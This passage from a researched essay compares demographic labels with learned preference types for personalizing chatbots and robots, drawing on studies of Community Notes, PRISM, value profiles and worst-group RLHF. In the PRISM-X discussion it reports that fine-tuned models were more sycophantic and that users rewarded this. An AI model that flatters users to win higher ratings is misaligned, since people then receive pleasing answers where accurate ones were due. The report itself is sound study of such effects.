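- iₙ is the note term, which measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a single axis of viewpoint. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

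The system learns all these numbers from the ratings. Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and they form two camps, with factors of +0.8 and −0.8. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, a note factor of 0.625 fits perfectly, because it raises the first camp's predicted rating by 0.5 (0.8 × 0.625) and lowers the second's by the same amount. The note term stays at zero. If both camps rate a note 1, any note factor that raises the prediction for one camp lowers it for the other, so the note term has to rise to 0.5 instead.

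If only the first camp has rated a note, and everyone in it chose 1, either a high note term or a high factor would fit the ratings. The fitting procedure penalizes large values of both, but penalizes the note term five times as heavily. If the raters' positions are fixed, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty has a note term of 0.12 and a factor of 0.48. The note term cannot pass 0.12, no matter how many more people in that camp approve. X's publication rule depends mainly on the note term, so agreement across the axis counts more toward publication than agreement on one side, which is treated mostly as evidence of what that side likes.

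Types appeal to their defenders because a user's position depends only on how she has rated notes, and it moves if her ratings change. The system has no category for "conservative", but a user's position can still reflect her politics. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), who compared X's axis with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it corresponds to left and right, and partly to hostility toward elites.

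Andreou and Sirivianos then fitted the model again, with two axes, to 212.9 million ratings. They provisionally interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on it. They had no direct measure of anyone's trust or ideology, and they acknowledge that the second axis may partly reflect region or language.

The second axis matters for which notes get published. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of the fifth that divided raters least on the second axis, but only 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most. Adding the second axis would not by itself get the more divisive notes published, because their note terms are low in the two-axis model too. It would show that raters at one end of that axis find them helpful, which the single-axis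 model does not show. X would then have to decide what counts as bridging. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement across either would be more lenient.

Some people are barely represented in the system. The most active 1% of raters cast 23.1% of the ratings, and the top 10% cast 61.5%, so a small minority largely determines where the axes lie. Notes in Greek script make up 0.08% of the total and typically get 19 ratings each, compared with 37 overall. X publishes 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The gap closes when Andreou and Sirivianos adjust for the number of ratings, so it seems to result from a shortage of Greek-speaking raters rather than from the bridging rule. Of the ten language communities they examine, only Hindi remains below the overall rate after this adjustment.

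Polis has a related difficulty, because nobody can vote on thousands of statements. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, collected about a million votes by some 90,000 people in four consultations, or roughly 11 votes each. Most of the table of votes is therefore blank, and Polis fills each blank with the average vote on that statement before it looks for groups. Other platforms predict the missing votes with more elaborate models. Lequeu and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in how well they preserve the groups and the level of agreement. In their illustrative example, a model predicts 75% of the missing votes correctly, but approval of a popular statement drops from 80% to 40%.

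The legitimacy that comes from people's conduct therefore rests partly on predictions of that conduct, and it extends only to people who take part. Revel and Pénigaud sensibly argue that people must be able to recognize themselves in the picture such a system gives of them, and that governments should use the system to inform debate, not to make binding decisions.

### A number small enough to test

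The remaining argument is that validating a few preference types is more practical than validating separate behavior for every user. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered leg exoskeletons, which help people walk. In the United States, the rules for medical exoskeletons require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer might put three walking styles through that process, but is unlikely to do so with a separate style for every customer.

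Their method, PREC, therefore learns a fixed number K of reward models and trains one robot controller on each. It sorts users into clusters much as EM-DPO does, with two differences. Before it uses any ratings, it trains a shared network on recordings of movement alone, so mistaken ratings cannot distort what that network learns. It also assigns each user to one cluster but gives her a small weight in the others, which keeps the reward model for a small cluster from fitting its members' quirks too closely.

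Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 simulated users, each of whom rated 50 or 100 short clips as good or bad. They measured average satisfaction among all users and among the worst-off 30%, as well as the geometric mean, which is lower when satisfaction is unequal. With three or five clusters, PREC did better on all three measures than a single controller for everyone. It also did better than methods that model each user separately, including a version of Variational Preference Learning adapted to robots, because 50 or 100 ratings are too few to model a person reliably. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the ratings. Each simulated user's preferences were a fixed weighting of three qualities, such as stability and energy use. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

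Having only a few controllers to validate is a good reason to group people, but it doesn't favor learned types over demographic labels, since five age bands would also give a manufacturer five controllers. Types are the more practical choice only if they fit people better than the same number of demographic groups would. Sorensen and colleagues report that they do in three datasets of ratings and opinions.

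### The number of types and the choice of questions

In PREC, the manufacturer chooses K, the number of types. Kim and colleagues present this as an advantage, since strict regulation may call for fewer controllers, but it also makes a person's type depend on that choice. With two types, the woman in Leeds might be grouped with everyone who likes brevity, and with eight, only with people who like brevity and dislike examples. Sorensen and colleagues likewise ran their clustering with two, four and eight groups. X keeps its viewpoint model to one axis "to avoid overfitting", and expects to add more as its data grow.

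Statistical tests can narrow the choice of how many axes to use. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted two axes to randomly shuffled ratings, which contained no information about viewpoints. Each axis still accounted for half of the variation in the notes' positions, so noise alone can produce what looks like a strong second axis. A better test is whether an extra axis helps to predict ratings that were not used to fit the model. An extra axis did not help on the shuffled data. On real ratings, the first axis cut the typical error from 0.377 to 0.309, the second cut it to 0.290, and the third only to 0.289. The data therefore support two axes and at most a weak third.

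But this test measures average error, which can hide a large benefit to a small group. Suppose that 1.5% of ratings come from people with a distinct outlook, and that a third axis would cut the error on those ratings by a fifth. The overall error would fall by about 0.3%, which is what Andreou and Sirivianos measured for the third axis. An axis that is nearly useless to everyone could produce the same result. Someone has to decide how small a group deserves its own type, which is a question of fairness.

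Defenders of learned types can fairly reply that someone also chooses the number of demographic labels. Benthall and Haynes recount that the United States census added the category "quadroon" in 1890 and dropped it in 1900, and that "mulatto" appeared in some censuses and not others until 1930. Learned types are no more arbitrary than these categories. Still, a developer can go from four types to eight without any user noticing, whereas census categories are public and people can campaign to change them, as parents of mixed-race children did before the 2000 census.

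The types that emerge depend on the questions people answer. In ratings of offensive conversations, Sorensen and colleagues found clusters that differed in tolerance for offensive language. In a political survey the clusters differed in ideology, and in the PRISM data some people preferred simple answers and others nuanced ones. One person could belong to a different type in each dataset, and none of those types would describe her in general. The types also depend on which answers raters see. Zhang and colleagues showed that raters seldom see an answer that leans toward traditional values, so a type defined by a preference for such answers has little chance to form.

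Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether their second dimension was an artifact of this kind. They set aside all the notes about COVID and Ukraine, learned each rater's position from the other eight topics, and used those positions to predict ratings of the notes they had set aside. The second dimension improved predictions for both topics more than the first did, and it gave no improvement when they shuffled its values among the raters. So people do carry something from one topic to another. It may not be trust in institutions, because the dimension in this test corresponded only weakly to the one they had interpreted that way. All ten topics came from notes on X, so the test doesn't show whether a viewpoint learned there would predict anything about how someone prefers to have index funds explained.

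### Types that nobody speaks for

Young's distinction between groups and aggregates raises a different objection. Even a stable, well-founded type has no members in the ordinary sense, because the people in it don't know that it exists. Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Media*, explain why this matters using the idea of common knowledge, from the philosopher David Lewis and the economist Robert Aumann. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People from around the world may all speak English, but they will keep to their own languages until they discover this about one another. Similarly, thousands of users may dislike being lectured by a chatbot, but if none of them knows about the others, they can't choose a spokesperson or complain together.

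One remedy is to tell people which type they belong to. Weyl and colleagues propose that social media platforms mark each post with the communities that broadly accept it or disagree about it. Their communities include clusters of people with shared attitudes as well as groups that people join openly. Polis already shows participants a map of the opinion groups while they vote. A developer could also invite people from each type onto a panel, where they could object to answers and raise subjects nobody had asked about, as Phillips wanted representatives to do. Deliberative polling, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue before answering questions about it, is a precedent. Revel and Pénigaud quote its inventor, James Fishkin, as wanting the sample to be representative "in both demographics and attitudes".

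These remedies would make learned types more like demographic labels. Once a type has a name, a public description and people who speak for it, outsiders will form beliefs about its members, and the members may start to behave as they think the type should. The charge of essentialism then applies to types too. The remaining difference would be that a person could leave a type by choosing differently, at least where the system keeps updating its estimates.

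## How well each predicts preferences, and whom each serves badly

Researchers usually compare demographic labels with learned descriptions of a person by hiding some of the person's ratings and testing which description predicts them better. On most tasks, the person's other ratings predict the hidden ones far better than demographics do, with political opinion the main exception.

### How much a description tells a model

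Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a language model to predict ratings from the rated item alone. Other copies also received a description of the rater, which could be her demographics, a value profile or some of her past ratings. The test used raters whom none of the copies had met in training, and it scored each description as follows:

usable information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

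The loss on one rating is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. A description that doesn't improve the predictions has no usable information.

In the example of the woman in Leeds, type A picks the concise answer 80% of the time, type B picks it 30% of the time, and the types are equally common. Knowing a person's type cuts the average loss from 0.993 to 0.802 bits. If a label divides people into two groups of equal size, with type A making up 60% of one and 40% of the other, knowing the label cuts the loss only to 0.985 bits. The label has about 4% of the usable information that the type has, although a pollster would call a 20-point difference between the groups large.

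The data came from six sources. Sorensen and colleagues rest their conclusions on the four with more than 30,000 ratings:

- OpinionQA, a set of American opinion polls, here with about 10,000 respondents
- a collection of online comments that 864 people judged for hate speech
- DICES, in which 160 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic
- ValuePrism, a set of moral judgments in which each "rater" is a stated value, right or duty instead of a person

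Past ratings generally had the most usable information, followed by value profiles and then demographics. The profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the past ratings. A full set of demographic labels usually gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement on the datasets that have them, which excludes ValuePrism. Profiles predicted better than the labels on all of these datasets except OpinionQA, where the labels include political affiliation, which predicted people's answers well.

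The comparison favors the profiles, because they drew on people's ratings and the labels did not. The number of ratings varied at random, averaging about 37 per person on OpinionQA and about 200 on DICES. Few chatbot users will ever rate 200 answers. The experiment shows which description is better when a system has both demographic labels and plenty of ratings, but it leaves open what to do for someone who has just signed up.

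Sorensen and colleagues also tested types directly. They had the model predict every rating under each of 100 candidate profiles, then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when they assigned each rater to the profile that fit her best. Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in a person's past ratings on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA. On both, eight clusters did about as well as a separate profile for every rater. Clusters kept a smaller share for hate speech and moral judgments, though still at least a fifth.

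The clusters also beat the best single demographic variable that had at least as many groups. Two clusters did better than country on DICES, and four did better than religiosity on hate speech and than ideology on OpinionQA, where the clusters largely follow ideology. This is unsurprising, since the clusters are chosen to fit the ratings as closely as possible. Demographic labels still added something, because the model usually predicted best when Sorensen and colleagues gave it both demographics and a value profile.

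### Labels that work like a name

A model's predictions can improve when it receives demographic labels even if it learns nothing about the groups. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) showed this with five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 American annotators, who rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with an arbitrary ID number for the annotator; and the text with both the demographic attributes and the ID number.

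They split the data in two ways. In the first split, the model had already seen other ratings by the same annotators, and only the texts were new. Labels improved its predictions on all five tasks, but ID numbers improved them much more, and adding labels to the IDs brought no further gain. In the second split, the annotators were new to the model, and neither labels nor IDs noticeably improved predictions over using the text alone.

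An ID number can't be expected to help a model predict the ratings of someone it has never encountered, but demographic labels should help if the model has learned anything general. If women tend to find a certain sort of email less polite than men do, a model that knows this will predict better for women it hasn't seen before. To explain why labels failed to help with new people, Orlikowski and colleagues split the annotators the model had already seen into those with a unique combination of labels and those who shared theirs with many others. Labels improved predictions most for people with unique combinations and did not consistently improve them for people with common ones. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those four labels identify her as surely as an ID would, and the model can learn her habits.

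This is strong evidence against using these four labels to predict individuals on these tasks. It doesn't cover politics or religion, and all the annotators were in the United States. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge that demographics helped and IDs did not in an earlier study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues (2023), and they don't know why the results differ. They note that other researchers have found the strongest effects when the text concerns the annotator's own group, such as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. Averaging predictions over thousands of miscellaneous tweets and emails would mostly hide such an effect.

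The result for new annotators also matters for P-DPO, which has only its generic embedding to offer a newcomer.

### Rankings that change with age

At the level of groups, labels look much more important. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and said which was better. The researchers, who work for Prolific, a company that recruits study participants, balanced the sample across 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. They extended the Bradley-Terry model so that a person's age, ethnicity and politics could each raise or lower a language model's appeal. This separates the influence of the three labels when one participant is, for instance, young,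 Hispanic and a Democrat.

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. But among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom.

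These results are compatible with those of Sorensen and of Orlikowski, because a difference between group averages can be easy to detect but of little use for predicting what one member will choose. For the label with 60% of one group and 40% of the other in type A, the first group picks the concise answer 60% of the time and the second 50%. With 2,000 choices from each group, that ten-point gap is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the label, the best strategy for guessing individual choices is to guess "concise" for everyone, which is right 55% of the time. With the label, guesses are right 60% of the time for the first group and 50% for the second, which still averages 55%, so the label doesn't improve them. Someone who knew each person's type would be right 75% of the time.

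Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Many of the 28 models are so close together that Petrova and colleagues can't tell them apart statistically, and a slight change in how often one of these models wins can move it several places. Some of the difference between age groups may also come from the topics participants chose, which a chatbot can identify without being told anyone's age. Older people may ask more often about health, for example, and younger people about programming.

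The finding matters to a developer choosing which model to release, whatever its cause. A company that tested only on people under 35 might have chosen Magistral and disappointed its older customers. This is a reason to recruit raters of all ages, but not to tell the model its current user's age.

### Users who came back after two years

Researchers have developed most personalization methods with simulated users, so the experiment by Kirk and colleagues with real people is unusually valuable. The 530 participants, from 52 countries, had rated answers for the PRISM dataset in 2023. Two years later they talked to four models without knowing which was which. One of the models had learned from their own earlier ratings.

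| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the generic model, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with individual embeddings (P-DPO) | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Generic Llama model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Model with a description of the user in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Pooled ratings account for most of the improvement over the generic model. Individual embeddings added 1.46 points, a small but statistically significant gain, and made no significant difference to which model people ranked first after a full conversation. P-DPO learned from an average of about 46 ratings per person, and the gain might be larger with more ratings. It might also be larger for people with unusual tastes, but an average across 530 people can't show that.

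Overall, the prompted model did worse than no personalization. Kirk and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt, each with a small and a large version of Llama. One gave the participant's demographics, and the other added a GPT-4o summary of her stated preferences, earlier conversations and ratings. They call the differences between these conditions minimal and mostly report them together, but ratings averaged 52 with demographics alone and 59 with the summary added. That gap is wider than the one between P-DPO and the generic model. P-DPO averaged 65, which puts the generic model at about 59, so the prompt with the summary did roughly as well as the generic model and the demographic prompt did about seven points worse.

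The prompted models gave the shortest answers and the fine-tuned ones the longest, and each additional 100 characters in the opening answer multiplied its odds of being the favorite by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, prompting no longer reduced a model's chance of coming first, but P-DPO kept a significant lead over the generic model. A demographic prompt may therefore make a model less popular mainly by shortening its answers. The fine-tuned models were also more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and people rated sycophantic answers higher. Some of the satisfaction with fine-tuned models therefore came from sycophancy, which developers might prefer to avoid.

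Kirk and colleagues also tested a richer description by giving GPT-4o participants' demographics, their own descriptions of their values and the AI behavior they wanted, and transcripts of their four conversations. They then asked it to rank the models as each participant would. It picked the participant's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But across all participants, its rankings put the models in the same order as the real rankings, except that the top two were swapped.

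Participants also rated how they felt about six sources of personalization. They gave an average of 74.2 out of 100 to active methods, in which users state preferences or rate answers, and 52.5 to passive ones, which draw on demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physiological responses. Learned types can fall into either group, because a system can learn them from ratings or from chat logs. People seem to care more about whether they supplied the information on purpose than about whether the system uses it to assign a label or a type.

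### Raters who disagree with themselves

All these methods assume that a person has preferences stable enough to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one annotator had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 such pairs were inconsistent, as were 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

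This interpretation draws on survey research since the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If people are answering this way, a system that sorts them by their answers may not be grouping them by real preferences.

A defender of learned types can point out that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for some inconsistency. Someone who is permanently type A, and picks the concise answer 80% of the time, will choose differently on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Her preference is real but not overwhelming. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for weak preferences but object that such a model can't distinguish a weak preference from none, or from a reaction to wording.

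Inconsistency was also unevenly spread, which is a bigger problem for preference types. PluriHarms annotators with above-median inconsistency rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. A cluster of "tolerant" raters could therefore contain many people who were simply erratic. Part of the correlation may be an artifact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Even so, a developer who finds a tolerant type should check whether its members give the same answer twice before training a model on their preferences.

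Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in who was inconsistent, so a developer can't use age or education to screen out unreliable raters. Self-contradiction also limits how well any method can predict preferences. When Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ratings of four models with the ranking she gave in the same session, the two agreed on her favorite 68.8% of the time, so a method that predicts her favorite about 70% of the time does about as well as she does.

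### The label as a starting guess

A system can use a label for the first answer and rely on the user's choices afterward. The table uses Bayes' rule to show how quickly those choices outweigh the label for two people who pick the concise answer every time, one from the group with 60% in type A and one from the group with 40%.

| Concise choices so far | Probability of type A, 60% group | Probability of type A, 40% group | Predicted chance of a concise choice next, 60% group | Predicted chance of a concise choice next, 40% group |
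|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The demographic label changes the prediction by ten percentage points at first contact, but by only two after the user has made three choices, which is too little for any user to notice.

Each choice of a concise answer multiplies the odds that a user is type A by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, while membership in the group that is 60% type A multiplies them by 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the label is worth about two fifths of one choice. For the label to be worth as much as three choices, 95% of the group would have to be type A. Party affiliation may come close to that on some political questions, but these experiments give no evidence that age, gender or race comes close for answer style.

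When people choose inconsistently, the label affects predictions for longer. If 40% of everyone's choices are random, type A picks the concise answer 68% of the time and type B 38%, so each choice is weaker evidence of type. After three concise choices, the probabilities of type A for the two demographic groups are 0.90 and 0.79, instead of 0.97 and 0.93. The label would also keep affecting predictions for people who never rate anything, who are probably the majority in most products. For them, a developer has to choose between guessing from the label, giving the answer that suits people on average, and asking directly.

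### The worst-served group depends on the grouping

A system can predict well on average and still do badly by some of its users. Developers who want to prevent this can train with a worst-group objective, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues brought to chatbot training in 2024 under the name MaxMin-RLHF. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, write it roughly like this:

maximize over π: min over g of { E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

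Here π is the language model under training, r_g is the reward model for group g, and E is the average over prompts x and the model's answers y. The last term penalizes moving far from the original model, π_ref. The goal of training is to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Suppose one model gives 80% of users a satisfaction of 0.9 and the rest 0.5, while another gives them 0.75 and 0.7. The first has the higher average, 0.82 against 0.74, but ignoring the penalty, the second scores higher on the worst-group objective, 0.7 against 0.5.

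The formula doesn't specify what counts as a group, and the choice of groups can completely change the answer. Suppose satisfaction is 0.9 for type A and 0.5 for type B, and both types are equally common in two labeled groups.

| | Labeled group 1 | Labeled group 2 | Average for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Type B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average for the label | 0.7 | 0.7 | |

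An auditor who compares the labeled groups finds 0.7 for both and reports no gap, although half the users are badly served. If the types were instead split 60–40 in one group and 40–60 in the other, the auditor would find 0.74 and 0.66, a gap of 0.08, although the gap between the types is 0.40.

Preference types can also hide a badly served demographic group. Suppose a chatbot often misreads a regional dialect, and satisfaction is 0.5 for people who write in the dialect and 0.9 for everyone else, whether they like short answers or long ones. If half the users write in the dialect, and both preferences are equally common within each group, then average satisfaction is 0.7 for both preference types. Training for the worst-served type would give no priority to people who write in the dialect, because the two types have the same average.

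Checking satisfaction separately by preference type and by demographic group may miss combinations of the two that are served badly. If satisfaction is 0.9 for type A in group 1 and type B in group 2, 0.5 for the other two combinations, and all four are the same size, the average for every type and every group is 0.7. Checking each combination would reveal the difference, but it can leave few raters in each. Four types, five age bands and two genders make 40 combinations, so a panel of 1,000 raters would average 25 people per combination.

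Comparing rewards between groups is also difficult because people's choices don't put the groups' rewards on a common scale. Suppose group 1 values a concise answer at 1 and a detailed one at 0, group 2 has the opposite values, and the model gives a concise answer with probability p. The groups' average rewards are p and 1 − p, so the worst-group objective sets p to one half. Adding 1 to both of group 2's rewards doesn't change its choices, but raises its average reward to 2 − p. Group 1's average is then never higher than group 2's, so the objective sets p to 1 and everyone gets concise answers. The result therefore depends on a constant that the data can't determine. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by using each type's loss relative to its own model. Adding a constant doesn't change these losses, which are 1 − p and p, so the best compromise stays at one half.

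### Rare preferences

Worst-group training also requires a good estimate of what each group wants, and a small group supplies little data. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an early MaxMin-RLHF experiment with movie reviews, in which a majority preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The method came close to parity only when the minority made up about 20% of the population. Below that, its answers suited the minority less well as the minority's share shrank. The cause is sampling error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If a group contributes 200 of 10,000 comparisons, the error in its reward model will be about seven times that of the group that contributed the other 9,800.

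Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups differ in how they weigh a common set of traits. It learns the traits from everyone's comparisons and each group's weights from that group's own comparisons. This is much like the shared vectors in P-DPO, applied to groups. Mukherjee and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in win rate over MaxMin-RLHF, particularly where the minority is small. Sharing should help least where a group's tastes are most unlike everyone else's. The method doesn't allow negative weights, so a group that dislikes what others enjoy needs a trait of its own, which the method can learn only from that group's data.

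Personalized reward models have the same weakness. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately several of these models predict the choices of users with common preferences and users with rare ones. It used two benchmarks, Personal-LLM, which has simulated users, and DSP, which has several styles of preferred answer.

| Method | Personal-LLM, rare | Personal-LLM, common | DSP, rare | DSP, common |
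|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Individual embeddings (the approach behind P-DPO) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| One model with extra weight on rare preferences | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On DSP, Variational Preference Learning predicted rare preferences correctly only 31% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the model was evidently applying the majority's tastes to people with opposite ones. It did no better than a single reward model, which is consistent with the failure Kim and Kim describe, in which the model stops using its description of the user. Individual embeddings did far better, but a gap of 9 to 19 points remained.

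PAFO trains a specialist reward model for each preference group, then trains one model to reproduce all the specialists' judgments. On Personal-LLM, it improved accuracy for both groups. On DSP, accuracy for common preferences was practically the same as with a single reward model, whereas giving rare preferences extra weight had lowered it by more than two points. The finished model doesn't need a user's group as input, but training requires that information, which the benchmarks supply. Outside a benchmark, someone must first identify the rare groups, which are the hardest to find because they have few members.

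*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation of learned preference types. It uses 971 comparisons and 60 simulated raters, split equally into groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. The raters were clustered by the answers they liked, and each cluster got its own reward model. Compared with a single model fitted to all the raters, this reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The evidence is weak because the single model was right only 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The group it had served best became the worst served, although accuracy for that group rose from 56.2% to 63.5%. The paper refers to a majority and minorities, but the three groups were the same size, so the simulation can't show how well clustering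 serves a rare group.

Value profiles may have a different weakness. Sorensen and colleagues tested them only in English and expect them to work less well for people whose values are hard to put into words. This group could be large, and counting how common each type is would not reveal it.

### What a person should gain by giving a label

When a system asks someone for her age or ethnicity, she can reasonably expect better service in return. Vinith Suriyakumar, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Berk Ustun turned this into a test in *When Personalization Harms Performance* (2023), a study of prediction models that use group attributes. A model passes if it meets two conditions for every group:

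- The group gets predictions at least as accurate as those of a generic model that was trained without the attribute.
- The group gets predictions at least as accurate as it would by claiming to belong to any other group.

If the first condition fails, members would get better predictions by leaving the question blank, and if the second fails, they would get better predictions by lying. Either condition can fail while average accuracy rises. If a label improves accuracy by three points for 80% of people and lowers it by one point for the other 20%, the average gain is 2.2 points, but one person in five has disclosed personal information and gets less accurate predictions. Suriyakumar and colleagues found such failures in models for clinical prediction, where developers routinely include these labels. Checking the first condition requires training only one more model, without the label.

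The demographic prompt in PRISM-X appears to fail. Its average rating was about seven points below the generic model's, so at least one group must have rated it lower. The comparison is approximate because each participant saw only one kind of prompt. Jury learning is different because its labels describe the annotators, and the people who post comments are never asked for theirs.

The same test makes sense for learned types, although the user provides ratings instead of a label. Members of each type should do at least as well as they would with the pooled model or with another type's model. The average gain of 1.46 points in PRISM-X doesn't establish either condition, because it could combine a large benefit for some participants with a loss for others. If the second condition fails, users would also find it harder to switch types than to switch labels. Someone who suspects that her age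 band is giving her worse responses can enter a different one, but someone assigned to the wrong type would have to work out which answers to pick in order to leave it.

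## When treating people by category becomes stereotyping

A person can get accurate predictions from a system and still object that it stereotyped her. Philosophers disagree about what makes stereotyping wrong, and their answers affect the choice between demographic labels and learned preference types.

### Two routes to the same medical answer

Suppose the woman in Leeds has an irregular heartbeat, and her doctor has offered her two drugs that prevent clots, warfarin or apixaban. She asks a chatbot how they differ. A full answer would explain that warfarin requires regular blood tests and care with certain foods, that apixaban is taken as two tablets a day without routine clotting tests, and that either can cause serious bleeding. Instead, the chatbot sends her three short sentences saying that both drugs prevent clots, apixaban is less trouble, and her doctor can tell her more, with no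 mention of bleeding.

Two versions of the system give a user the same shortened answer. One shortens it because it has her age band. The other doesn't have her age, but it assigned her to type A after she picked three short answers about index funds.

Whether treating people by category is stereotyping depends partly on the definition. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) defines stereotyping neutrally as judging someone by their real or apparent group membership. In her example, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store sees someone in an official-looking uniform and expects that person to help. The child is stereotyping, but without prejudice or disrespect, and she harms nobody. Beeghly concludes that stereotyping is only sometimes wrong, so a theory has to identify the wrongful cases and explain what is wrong with them.

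### False and stubborn generalizations

Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalizations about groups, held in a way that makes them largely immune to counterevidence.

Blum rejects the common defense that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". Some members of a group may have a trait, but so do some members of every other group. The trait may be more common in the group, but a stereotype implies that a large majority of members have it. If 60% of people over 65 preferred short answers, compared with 40% of everyone else, a developer who assumed that older people want short answers would be wrong about two in five of them.

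A sound generalization can also be misused. Blum gives the example of Latino students, who had the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. He thinks a teacher shouldn't treat a Latino student as likely to drop out, but might reasonably watch for early signs of trouble and step in sooner. A chatbot could use an age band similarly, by putting a plain summary above the full answer or asking which one the user wants.

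Blum's account doesn't favor types over labels. "People who like short answers about money like short answers about medicine" is a generalization too, and the system in the example has no evidence for it. Resistance to counterevidence depends on how the developer built the system. An age band in the system prompt stays the same however many detailed follow-up questions the user asks, whereas EM-DPO would lower the probability of type A after the user chose one detailed answer. But a developer can also treat age as a starting guess that the user's choices soon outweigh, or fix the user's type permanently after three choices.

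An accurate generalization can still lead to worse judgments about individuals. Trakas (2025), in *Introduction to the book symposium*, describes the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot's view that several factors determine whether applying a stereotype makes a judgment more accurate. Puddifoot rejects the simpler view that a stereotype helps as long as it is accurate and people use it only when the evidence about a case is ambiguous. Her view suggests that developers should test how a label changes the answers as well as whether the generalization behind it is true. If the woman in Leeds mentions that her last three clotting tests were out of range, she evidently knows something about warfarin, and a system that interprets her message based on her age may miss this.

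### Treating someone as an individual

Another common way to put the complaint is that stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals. Beeghly illustrates this with a 1965 protest against Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter where staff refused to serve customers who looked gay. The Janus Society, an early gay rights group, handed out leaflets asking the staff to judge people by their behavior. Beeghly points out that this objection would apply even if young gay customers really were rowdier on average.

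Learned types partly meet the Janus Society's demand, because the system goes by what the user did. But it also relies on what other people did. The woman in Leeds chose short answers about index funds, and the system uses the choices of other members of type A to infer from this what she wants in answers about medicine. It is then judging her by other people's behavior, much as it does when it uses her age band.

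Another version of the complaint is that a system reduces a person to a number. Beeghly gives the example of Miné Okubo, whose family the United States government labeled "No. 13660" when it interned Japanese Americans in 1942. But a teacher who grades anonymously also reduces students to numbers, in order to be fair. Calling someone "type A" is therefore not insulting in itself, and whether it is objectionable depends on what the system does with the classification.

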